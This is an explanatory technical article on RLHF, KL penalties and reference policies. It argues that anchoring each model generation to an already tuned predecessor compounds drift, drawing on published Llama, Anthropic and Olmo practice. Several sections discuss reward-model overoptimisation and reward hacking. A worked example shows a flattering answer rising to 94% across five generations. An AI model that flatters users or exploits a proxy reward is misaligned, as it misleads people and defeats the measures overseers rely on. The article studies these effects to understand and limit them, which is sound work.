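# Compounding drift when each model generation is anchored to an already tuned predecessor

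## What does it mean to anchor a model to a reference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It is part of post-training, the work a developer does on a model after the first long round of training on general text. RLHF usually includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen earlier model, called the reference policy or the anchor. In the standard setup, the anchor is a lightly tuned model that has never been through RLHF. Some developers instead start a new release from the finished model of the last one, so the anchor is already a product of that release's tuning. This might lead to compounding drift, in which each generation stays close to its predecessor but the lineage as a whole ends up far from where it began.

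An older model can also influence a newer one without an anchor, by supplying some of its training data or grading its answers. Anchoring has the most exact mathematical description of the three, and that description starts with a single round of training.

### One round of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y | x). Training on general text yields a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base responds to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model,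 answers in two sentences and stops.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the recipe that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as the base model. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on these answers produced the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The training assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores.

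In the last stage, the model answers a third set of 31,000 prompts, and the reward model, rather than people, scores the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

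The reward model predicts people's preferences only roughly. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had held back from training, the models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time. Training therefore maximises a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what people want.

### The penalty and the policy it leads to

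In the reinforcement learning stage the trainer maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π, the policy in training. The reference π_ref stays frozen, and the coefficient β (beta) sets the price of leaving it. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler, in full) is also an average over the responses that π produces:

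KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

If π makes each of its answers twice as likely as the reference did, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A response that π gives often and the reference almost never gives adds a lot to the divergence, while one that π has stopped giving adds little.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the known closed form of the policy that maximises this objective:

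π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The policy π* that maximizes the objective J(π) is the reference's probability for each response, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective turns J(π) into −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x), averaged over prompts. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*. In the undated lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

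*How Many Samples Is RL Worth* (2026), a study of image generators whose algebra applies equally to text, shows that with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If the reference is right 10% of the time and β is 0.5, the factor is about 7.4 and the optimal policy is right about 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the optimal policy is almost always right. No single response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was, and a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the second limit applies to responses too rare to turn up in sampling.

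A policy can behave very differently from its reference while being only a short distance from it in nats. If the reference is right one time in ten, a policy that is always right and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers is log 10, or 2.3 nats, away.

Real runs depart from this ideal end point. Trainers estimate the divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) found that common ways of doing so do not optimise the stated objective. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting the same quantity directly into the loss adds a gradient that averages zero when the samples come from the current model, so the penalty does not systematically pull the model towards the reference, and the paper's runs with this method became unstable. A published β is therefore weak evidence of how closely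 a model was held to its reference.

### Four roles for one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. In the InstructGPT recipe, reinforcement learning started from the SFT checkpoint and used it as the reference policy. For the first batch, the SFT checkpoint was also the behaviour policy, which is the model that generates the training samples. SFT models generated most of the answers that the contractors ranked.

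That last role is brief, because after one update the samples come from a newer policy. PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a widely used relative of PPO that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt) draw a batch and then make several updates on it. To correct for the growing mismatch, they weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to that under the behaviour policy, and they clip the ratio when it is too far from one. Clipping also restrains the policy, but only relative to a recent snapshot of itself, so it slows movement away from the starting point without limiting the total distance.

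The behaviour policy can differ from the policy in training even when their weights are identical, because large systems use different software to generate text and to compute gradients. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on an open-weight Chinese model, describes discarding tokens whose probabilities under the two policies differ by more than a factor of two.

Papers also use "KL penalty" for quite different restraints. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the reference in GRPO may be the SFT checkpoint or, in iterative variants, the current policy. Its own controlled experiments penalized divergence from the snapshot that generated the samples. Such a penalty stabilizes each step but does not keep the model close to where the run started.

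The source of the preference data matters because it determines where the reward model is reliable. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a team can collect new comparisons on its current best policy, train a new reward model on them and repeat the process. In the original recipe, the reference model was also the source of the answers being compared. If a developer moves the reference forward but keeps the old comparisons, the policy stays near a model whose answers may be rare in the reward model's training data.

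Direct preference optimisation (DPO) still uses a reference, although it has no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the closed form above to express the reward through the policy. Up to a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, r(x, y) equals β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). The shared term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. DPO then adjusts π directly so that this implied reward is higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Every term in the loss is a ratio to the reference, so changing the reference changes what the model learns from the same preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model that had written the pairs as the reference. When that model was unavailable, they trained a substitute on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch.

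### Why a reward model needs an anchor

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which predates InstructGPT, gives several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the output and holds the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In tasks where people judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

Researchers have studied the second purpose most. Suppose that in every pair of answers people ranked, the longer one was better. A reward model trained on those rankings will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, and a policy trained to maximise that reward will learn to write answers that are too long. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward, which stands for true preferences, falls.

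Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, drew the curves. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the results:

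best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

Best-of-n means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b differ between the methods: a reflects how much gold reward increases over the initial distance, and b how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it also fit later data up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

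Gao and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty coefficient, β, did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance from the reference. The policy moved along the same curve but stopped sooner, much as it would with early stopping. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also warned against treating KL as a universal measure of optimisation, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n did, and because a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while using little KL.

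Later work has extended the curves more than it has revised them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, found that DPO-type methods also overoptimise and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how far a policy can safely move from its reference given the amount of preference data. In its model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the law closely. The fixed reference was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been tuned,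 so the KL budget excludes any distance between that model and its own base.

### The penalty in 2026

Early RLHF aimed to keep the policy at a set distance from the reference. According to Lambert, the 2019 work chose a target KL and used a feedback rule that raised β when the policy was too far from the reference and lowered it when the policy was too close. Practitioners have since moved to a small fixed β or no KL penalty.

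The choice between the two depends largely on the reward. For learned reward models, the penalty is still the normal choice, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it that way, often with the SFT model as reference. Reasoning models mostly train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Such a reward is harder to fool, and the penalty slows improvement. The GLM-5 team removed the KL term for faster improvement. Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He also reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward, so the final version omits it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength of the penalty by domain and sometimes sets it to zero for mathematics.

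*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that without the penalty, the objective contains no reference to the original model. The policy may still stay close to that model. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with β set to zero in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward improved, and cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions near the starting point. This is not guaranteed, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) warns that dropping the penalty invites exploitation wherever the reward comes from a learned model or from another language model acting as judge. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which task reward rises steadily, divergence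 from the reference climbs without bound, and scores on held-out tests fall, usually between steps 100 and 300.

The same guide advises keeping the original reference fixed when its purpose is to preserve the base model's abilities, since refreshing it weakens the anchor. The objective includes only one earlier model, π_ref, and the ceiling of exp(1/β) applies only to that model's probabilities. If a developer replaces π_ref with a newer model, the divergence starts again at zero in the next run, however far the lineage has already moved, and the penalty no longer directly limits the distance from the first model. To analyse repeated rounds, Gao and colleagues assumed that d adds up from one round to the next, and they left that assumption for others to test.

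## Do developers start new releases from tuned models?

Distances can add up in the way Gao and colleagues assumed only if a developer uses a tuned model as the next starting point or reference. In the best-documented cases of repeated RLHF, developers mostly did not do this. Anthropic returned to the same early checkpoint for every round in 2022, and Meta appears to have done much the same in 2023 and 2024. They carried text and judgments from round to round instead. Developers do continue from tuned weights for some point releases (such as a 3.1 after a 3.0), and the clear examples come from 2025 and 2026. There is little public information about the largest commercial models.

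### Weights, text and judgments

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the options for the weights. A developer can start each round from the original SFT model, from the policy that the last round produced, or from a blend of the last round's start and finish:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous result

The blend averages the two models weight by weight, in proportions set by η, which ranges from 0 to 1. The KL penalty is measured against the model each round starts from, so setting η to 1 gives full re-anchoring, while setting it to 0 keeps both the starting model and the reference fixed. Wolf and colleagues warn that a developer who continues from the last policy may be unable to remove bad behaviour learned in earlier rounds. The policy's answers may also have become so uniform that further training has little variation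 to learn from.

A new model that starts from an old model's weights inherits all of its behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has examined. Less carries over if the developer instead fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on answers sampled from the old model, because the new model has only those answers to learn from. The old model can also score or filter candidate answers, in which case the new model may pick up its preferences without training on any of the old model's text.

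A release can get its weights from one model and its fine-tuning text from another. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of how reasoning models came to write "Wait" so often, lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as the starting model for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made the release by fine-tuning that model on text from DeepSeek-R1.

### Anthropic's restarts

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes iterated online RLHF, a version of the repeated cycle that Ouyang and colleagues had outlined. Crowdworkers compared answers from the Anthropic team's latest policies, and the team added each batch of comparisons to the earlier ones before training the next reward model. The team repeated this for about five weeks, with new models roughly every week.

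The team noted that its use of "online" differed from the usual meaning, in which one model keeps training as data comes in: "we retrain a new model per iteration". Every RLHF run started from a context-distilled model, which the team had trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Wolf and colleagues also describe this work as restarting from the initial policy at every iteration.

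The KL penalty was also measured against the initial policy, but it was very weak. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so it usually took less than 0.1 points off the reward. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.1 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The restarts probably did far more than the penalty to keep drift from accumulating across iterations.

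The team could start over and still build on earlier rounds. In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 preference comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all used answers from the context-distilled model. The second policy's data came in roughly equal thirds from that model, best-of-n sampling and earlier RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Neither policy inherited RLHF-trained weights, so the advantage came through the preference data.

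RLHF tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, so comparisons collected on a single policy would become less varied. The team partly addressed this by deploying snapshots from several iterations, and from several points within a run, at the same time.

### Llama 2's five versions

Meta took a similar approach a year later and ran into a clear case of regression. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators supplied more than 1.4 million preference comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, the team collected comparisons on the latest model's answers to keep the reward model accurate on them.

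Until V4, the team used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, which meant sampling several answers to each prompt from the 70-billion-parameter chat model and fine-tuning on the best one. The team also trained the smaller chat models on these answers. After V4, it added a PPO stage, starting from the rejection sampling checkpoint.

Through V3, the candidate answers came only from the version immediately before, so V3 trained only on samples from V2. The model kept improving overall, and after V3 it scored higher than ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to Meta's own reward models. But V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. The team noticed this by reading the outputs and suggested that research on forgetting in neural networks might help explain it.

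For later versions, the team added top-scoring samples from all previous versions, including V1 and V2, to the pool of answers. Touvron and colleagues report that this considerably improved performance and addressed the regression. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much performance was lost or whether all of it was recovered.

The best evidence on whether V3 inherited V2's weights is a remark about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, in which the team describes "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". If that was true throughout, V3 could not have lost its ability to rhyme through inherited weights. Perhaps V2 wrote few good rhymes, or the reward model rarely chose them, so V3 had little to learn from. The repair fits this explanation, since the only change the team describes was to the data. But the remark is isolated,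 and "base model" could mean either the pretrained model or the SFT model. Elsewhere the team describes a model "iteratively refined" by RLHF, which suggests that each version continued from the last. The loss more likely came through the data, but the paper does not establish this.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses no reference model. The PPO stage penalised divergence from an "original policy", with a penalty coefficient β of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, but Touvron and colleagues do not say which checkpoint this was. If it was the rejection sampling checkpoint from which PPO started, the reference had already been through RLHF.

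The team also initialised its reward models from chat model checkpoints, so that each would have the chat model's knowledge. They reasoned that a mismatch in knowledge could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations (confident but false statements). This choice also means that the reward model and the chat model may share blind spots.

*ALMA* (2024), which presents a method for aligning models with very few human labels, reports a problem similar to Llama 2's. When only the latest model supplied answers for the next round of fine-tuning, the outputs contained more hallucinations, and performance fell on some kinds of prompt, including science and mathematics. The initial SFT models had stayed accurate on these prompts because their training data included correct answers. Old and new models had complementary strengths, much as Meta had found with rhyme.

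### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes each round as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by DPO. Meta fine-tuned pretrained checkpoints and then applied DPO to the resulting SFT models. This probably means that every round started from pretrained weights, though the paper does not state this explicitly. It gives a β of 0.1 for DPO but does not name the reference policy.

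Inheritance through generated text is much easier to trace. For each prompt, the team typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from the latest chat model, usually the best checkpoint of the previous round, and a reward model selected one for fine-tuning. The team trained the reward model on preference data from all rounds so far, but the DPO training of the policy used mainly the most recent batches.

Most of the fine-tuning data was model-generated, and in the early rounds it contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, and too many answers with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". The team wrote rules to remove such examples or reduce their share. Without that cleaning, a model trained from fresh weights would have learned the same habits from the data.

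Meta also found in early experiments that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own outputs did not help and sometimes made it worse, whereas the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a good deal when they trained on text from a larger model. For programming tasks, the team added an outside check. The model wrote solutions and tests, a computer ran them, and the model revised whatever failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. The process produced about a million training dialogues whose quality did not depend solely on the model's own judgment, although the model did write the tests.

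The Llama 3 team also used earlier versions of the model to grade code samples. Each sample could earn one point for correctness and one for style, and the team kept only those that earned both. Benchmark results initially fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many examples with difficult prompts. The team then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. This restored the difficult material, but the earlier model's scores still determined which of these samples were used to train the new model.

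### Releases that continue from tuned weights

The clearest recent example of inherited weights comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its intermediate checkpoints and training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training Olmo 3 Think 32B with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days. After the release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, about four times as long, to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. VentureBeat quotes Ai2 as saying that the extra training reused the same reinforcement learning dataset and gained more than five points on AIME, a mathematics competition.

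Resuming a run differs from re-anchoring, because a resumed run can keep whatever reference it had. "We continued training from the last release" could describe either. (Some developers also replace the reference partway through a single run, for reasons that have more to do with training efficiency.)

Another organisation can also start from the tuned weights. AIML-TUDA made *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* by training Ai2's finished Olmo 3 7B Think for about one more epoch of reinforcement learning (1,850 steps) with the same recipe. Ai2's own 3.1 releases, listed on its *Olmo 3.1* page, include a further-trained 32B Think but not this 7B model.

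Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus is named after its actual parent. *Inherited, Not Invented* lists it as Phi-4 with added supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Model names mislead about ancestry often enough that researchers now check it. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, traced the ancestry of 21 published checkpoints in seven lineages. It found that the base model for Nemotron-Cascade, an Nvidia release, is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. The listed parent of the SFT version of SmolLM2, a small open model, is a variant with a longer context window, not the published base model. Anyone who measured the SFT model's divergence from the published base would therefore be using a slightly wrong starting checkpoint.

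Even when each release's ancestry is correctly identified, a single chain of releases provides limited evidence. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that within one round, when each stage starts from the last one's checkpoint, a single sequence cannot separate what a stage added from what it inherited. The researchers therefore trained models along five paths, for example with DPO before GRPO in one and after it in another. Outsiders who study commercial releases usually have only one path to examine.

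### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Google publishes short statements on whether its models are based on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the next release as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes every later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family the same way, and Google's summary for Gemma 4, its open-weight family, follows the same pattern.

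According to these statements, models inherit from earlier releases within a generation but not across generations. But "based on" could mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro continues from the finished weights of Gemini 3 Pro, or that it is a new round of post-training on the same pretrained model. The phrase is broad enough that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) uses it for a model that generates pictures. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash with dates between May and August 2026, but the numbering doesn't show whether each one continued from the last.

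The InstructGPT paper and the work by Bai and colleagues describe what OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively, did in 2022. Both companies have released many models since, and the methods in those papers are no evidence of whether today's GPT and Claude models start from tuned models.

| Model | Starting weights | Reference | Inherited data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Context-distilled model, every round | The initial policy | Comparisons of earlier models' answers | Bai and colleagues |
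| Llama 2-Chat, V1 to V5 | "Base model" for each version, by one remark | None in rejection sampling; checkpoint not disclosed for PPO | Best answers from the previous version, later from all versions | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | Pretrained checkpoint, apparently every round | Not disclosed | Answers from the latest models, partly filtered by earlier ones | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
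| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Tuned weights from the Olmo 3 Think run | As in the resumed run | The same reinforcement learning dataset, repeated | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | "Based on Gemini 3 Pro"; checkpoint not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not covered by the dependency statement | Google DeepMind |

Saying that a model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one rules out only inherited weights. A newly pretrained model can still learn from its predecessors' text, even before post-training begins. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the later training of Olmo 3 Base to prepare it for post-training. *Inherited, Not Invented* found that MiMo-7B, the starting model for one reinforcement learning run, already wrote "Wait" often before the run began, whereas Qwen2.5-32B almost never did. A developer who goes back to the base model discards the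 last release's weights, but may keep some of its behavior if the base model was trained on enough of that release's output.

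## How do small deviations add up across generations?

Re-anchoring makes each generation's trained policy the starting point for the next generation's tilt. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes such a pipeline, which uses the SFT model as the reference in the first iteration and the previous fine-tuned checkpoint in every later one. If every round reaches its optimum, we can derive the final policy from the closed form for a single round.

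### The policy after k generations

Write π_0 for the first reference, and r_1, r_2 and so on for the rewards that successive generations maximise. The first generation ends at

π_1(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp( r_1(x, y) / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". It leaves out the normalising sum Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. The second generation applies the same formula with π_1 as its reference. Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so after k generations

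π_k(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp( [ r_1(x, y) + … + r_k(x, y) ] / β )

The first reference appears once in this formula, however long the chain, while the sum of rewards gains a term with every generation.

If the reward never changes, the exponent after k generations is k · r/β, or r divided by β/k. Five generations at a β of 1 therefore end at the same policy as one run from the original reference at a β of 0.2. The developer has effectively cut the penalty to a fifth without changing β. If all five runs used the original reference instead, each would produce the same policy, π_1.

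If the rewards differ, their sum is k times their average, so the chain again ends where a single run at β/k would end, this time on the average reward. *Leverage the Average* (2020) found this averaging more generally in reinforcement learning algorithms that penalise each new policy for moving away from the previous one.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives the same sum for models that answer questions about images, with a new reference after each of three training stages. It also states that replacing the reference prevents "cross-stage KL accumulation". This is true only of divergence from the newest reference, because divergence from π_0 depends on the whole sum.

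### Yesterday's posterior, today's prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the one-round solution as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. β determines how much weight the evidence gets. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty keeps the update small, while training without one amounts to treating the evidence as "absolute truth".

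In a re-anchored lineage, each generation's posterior becomes the next generation's prior. This is the right way to handle new evidence. A doctor who orders a second, different test should start from the probability that the first test left, but one who updates five times on the same lab report will end up nearly certain from a single result. A developer does the equivalent of rereading the report by re-anchoring while keeping the old reward model, or by training a new reward model on the same comparisons.

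Partial reuse can give older comparisons more chances to shift the policy. Anthropic in 2022, and apparently Meta for Llama 3, restarted every policy, so the pooled comparisons from all rounds influenced each one only once. If a developer combined the same pooling with re-anchoring, the first batch of comparisons, collected on the weakest models, would influence all k rewards, and the latest batch only one.

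Korbak and colleagues also explain that a model trained on reward alone, without a penalty, ends up giving only the highest-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Repeating one reward drives β/k towards zero, so a long enough chain approaches the same collapse even though every round included the penalty meant to prevent it. The end point is milder with rewards of 0 and 1, because all the rewarded responses tie. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that the exact solution then approaches the original model restricted to rewarded responses, with their relative frequencies unchanged.

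### A flattering answer over five generations

Suppose that on some prompt the first reference flatters the user one time in ten. The reward model scores flattering answers 1 and all others 0, and β is 1. Each generation then multiplies the odds of flattery by e, about 2.72.

| Generation | Probability of flattery | Step divergence (nats) | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | – | 0 |
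| 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.115 | 0.408 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.117 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.076 | 1.584 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.037 | 1.958 |

A generation's step divergence is its KL divergence from its immediate predecessor, and its total divergence is its KL divergence from the first reference, generation 0. The five step divergences sum to 0.42 nats, but the total divergence after the fifth step is 1.96 nats, almost five times as much. If the reference were fixed at generation 0, every later generation would flatter 23% of the time and stay 0.073 nats from generation 0.

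The step divergences are largest in the middle of the table and then shrink. By the fifth generation the step is half the size of the first, and a developer who tracked only that number might conclude that the lineage was settling down, without seeing that it is settling on nearly universal flattery. The last step also adds 0.37 nats to the total, ten times its own size.

The late steps shrink only because β stays at 1. A trainer could instead adjust β to hold each generation's divergence near a target, as the 2019 work did within a single run. Going from 94.3% flattery to 100% would take 0.059 nats, so a trainer who allowed 0.1 nats per generation could reach 100% in one generation.

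### Why the steps understate the distance

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. The direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. KL divergence breaks this rule, and two generations are enough to see why:

KL(π_2 ‖ π_0) = KL(π_2 ‖ π_1) + E[ log π_1(y | x) − log π_0(y | x) ], averaged over responses from π_2

The first term is the second generation's step divergence. The second term is like the first generation's step divergence, but averaged over π_2's responses instead of π_1's. If both generations shift in the same direction, π_2 produces more of the responses that the first step already made more likely. In the flattery example, the first step's log-ratio averages 0.073 over π_1's responses and 0.292 over π_2's. Adding the second step's 0.115 gives a total of 0.408 (allowing for rounding), more than double the sum of the two step divergences.

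For small steps there is a simple approximation:

KL(π_k ‖ π_0) ≈ Var( r_1 + … + r_k ) / (2β²)

Var is the variance of the summed reward over the first reference's responses to a prompt. If every generation has the same reward, the sum after k generations is k times that reward, and its variance is k² times as large. If the rewards are uncorrelated across responses, their variances add, and the total grows in proportion to k. Ten steps of 0.001 nats each come to about 0.1 nats if the rewards are the same and 0.01 nats if they are uncorrelated.

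The square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues call d, therefore behaves much like a length. Steps in the same direction add up, while steps in unrelated directions combine by Pythagoras' rule. Gao and colleagues assume that d adds from round to round, which corresponds to every round pushing in the same direction. This assumption can hold well beyond small steps. In the flattery example, the square roots of the five step divergences sum to 1.42, and the square root of the total divergence is 1.40. But if each round corrected a different fault, the assumption would overstate how far the lineage had moved.

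Splitting the same drift into more steps makes the step divergences even less informative. Fifty generations at a β of 10 would end at the same 94.3% flattery, but their step divergences would sum to only about 0.04 nats. Limiting the divergence at each step, or even the sum across all steps, therefore doesn't limit the total drift. No developer makes fifty releases this way, but a single training run that keeps replacing its reference could plausibly take that many steps.

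### Signal, shared error and fresh error

Whether the steps point the same way depends on the rewards, and mostly on their mistakes. The reward in generation i can be split into three parts:

r_i = s + b + e_i

Here s is the true signal, what people would want on reflection. The shared error b is the same in every generation, and the fresh error e_i is independent across generations and averages zero. After k generations the sum contains k · s and k · b. The fresh errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only as the square root of k. After 25 generations, the signal and the shared error are 25 times as large as after one, and the accumulated fresh error is about five times as large.

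Fresh error therefore fades relative to the signal, which is the benefit of the averaging in *Leverage the Average*. If the reward models in a lineage made truly independent mistakes, re-anchoring would produce a policy that follows the true signal more faithfully than any single round could, much as a panel of judges is more reliable than any one judge.

An error that every generation's reward model shares does not fade over time. In the flattery example, suppose people on reflection would value a flattering answer at −0.5 and a plain one at 0, and every reward model overrates flattery by 1.5. The net reward for flattery is then 1, the value used in the table above. Over five generations, the average proxy reward rises from 0.10 to 0.94, while the average true reward falls from −0.05 to −0.47.

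The shared error stays in the same proportion to the signal throughout, but the chain still multiplies the combined margin they give one answer over another. If that margin favored flattery by only 0.1, a single generation would raise its probability from 10% to about 11%, which few evaluations would notice. Fifty generations would raise it to 94%.

Real errors probably fall somewhere between shared and fresh. If the errors in any two generations have correlation ρ, and σ is the typical size of one error, the accumulated error has a typical size of

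σ · √( k + k(k − 1)ρ )

If each generation adds an error with standard deviation σ, the total drift after ten generations has a standard deviation of 3.2σ when the errors are uncorrelated, 4.4σ when the correlation between them is 0.1, 7.4σ when it is 0.5, and 10σ when the errors are identical. Even a weak correlation eventually accounts for most of the variance. At 0.1, this happens after 11 generations, and from then on the drift grows increasingly in proportion to the number of generations rather than its square root.

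Errors can also offset one another. If the second generation's reward model gave flattery a reward of −1 instead of 1, the probability of flattery would fall from 23.2% back to exactly 10%. This could happen if annotators comparing answers from a model that flatters too much mark the flattery down. Removing the error reverses the drift much more slowly. Suppose the developer fixes the reward model after the fifth generation, so that flattery gets its true value of −0.5. The next generation, anchored to the fifth, would still flatter 90.9% of the time, and it would take ten corrected generations to get back to 10%. Restarting from the first reference with the corrected reward would give 6.3% in one round.

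*TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that when a model biased by noisy preferences becomes the reference in iterative DPO, its bias carries into the next objective, and that successive rounds may amplify such errors. These are separate effects in the algebra. The bias carries over even when the next reward neither favors nor penalizes it, but it grows only if the next reward contains the same error. Whether re-anchoring averages out mistakes or accumulates them therefore depends on how correlated the errors are across generations.

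That correlation is probably positive. Korbak and colleagues list several sources of bias in a reward model, including the annotation guidelines and the choice of annotators. A company that changes neither will collect new comparisons with the same bias. Meta's practice of initialising Llama 2's reward models from chat model checkpoints could also pass blind spots from one generation to the next.

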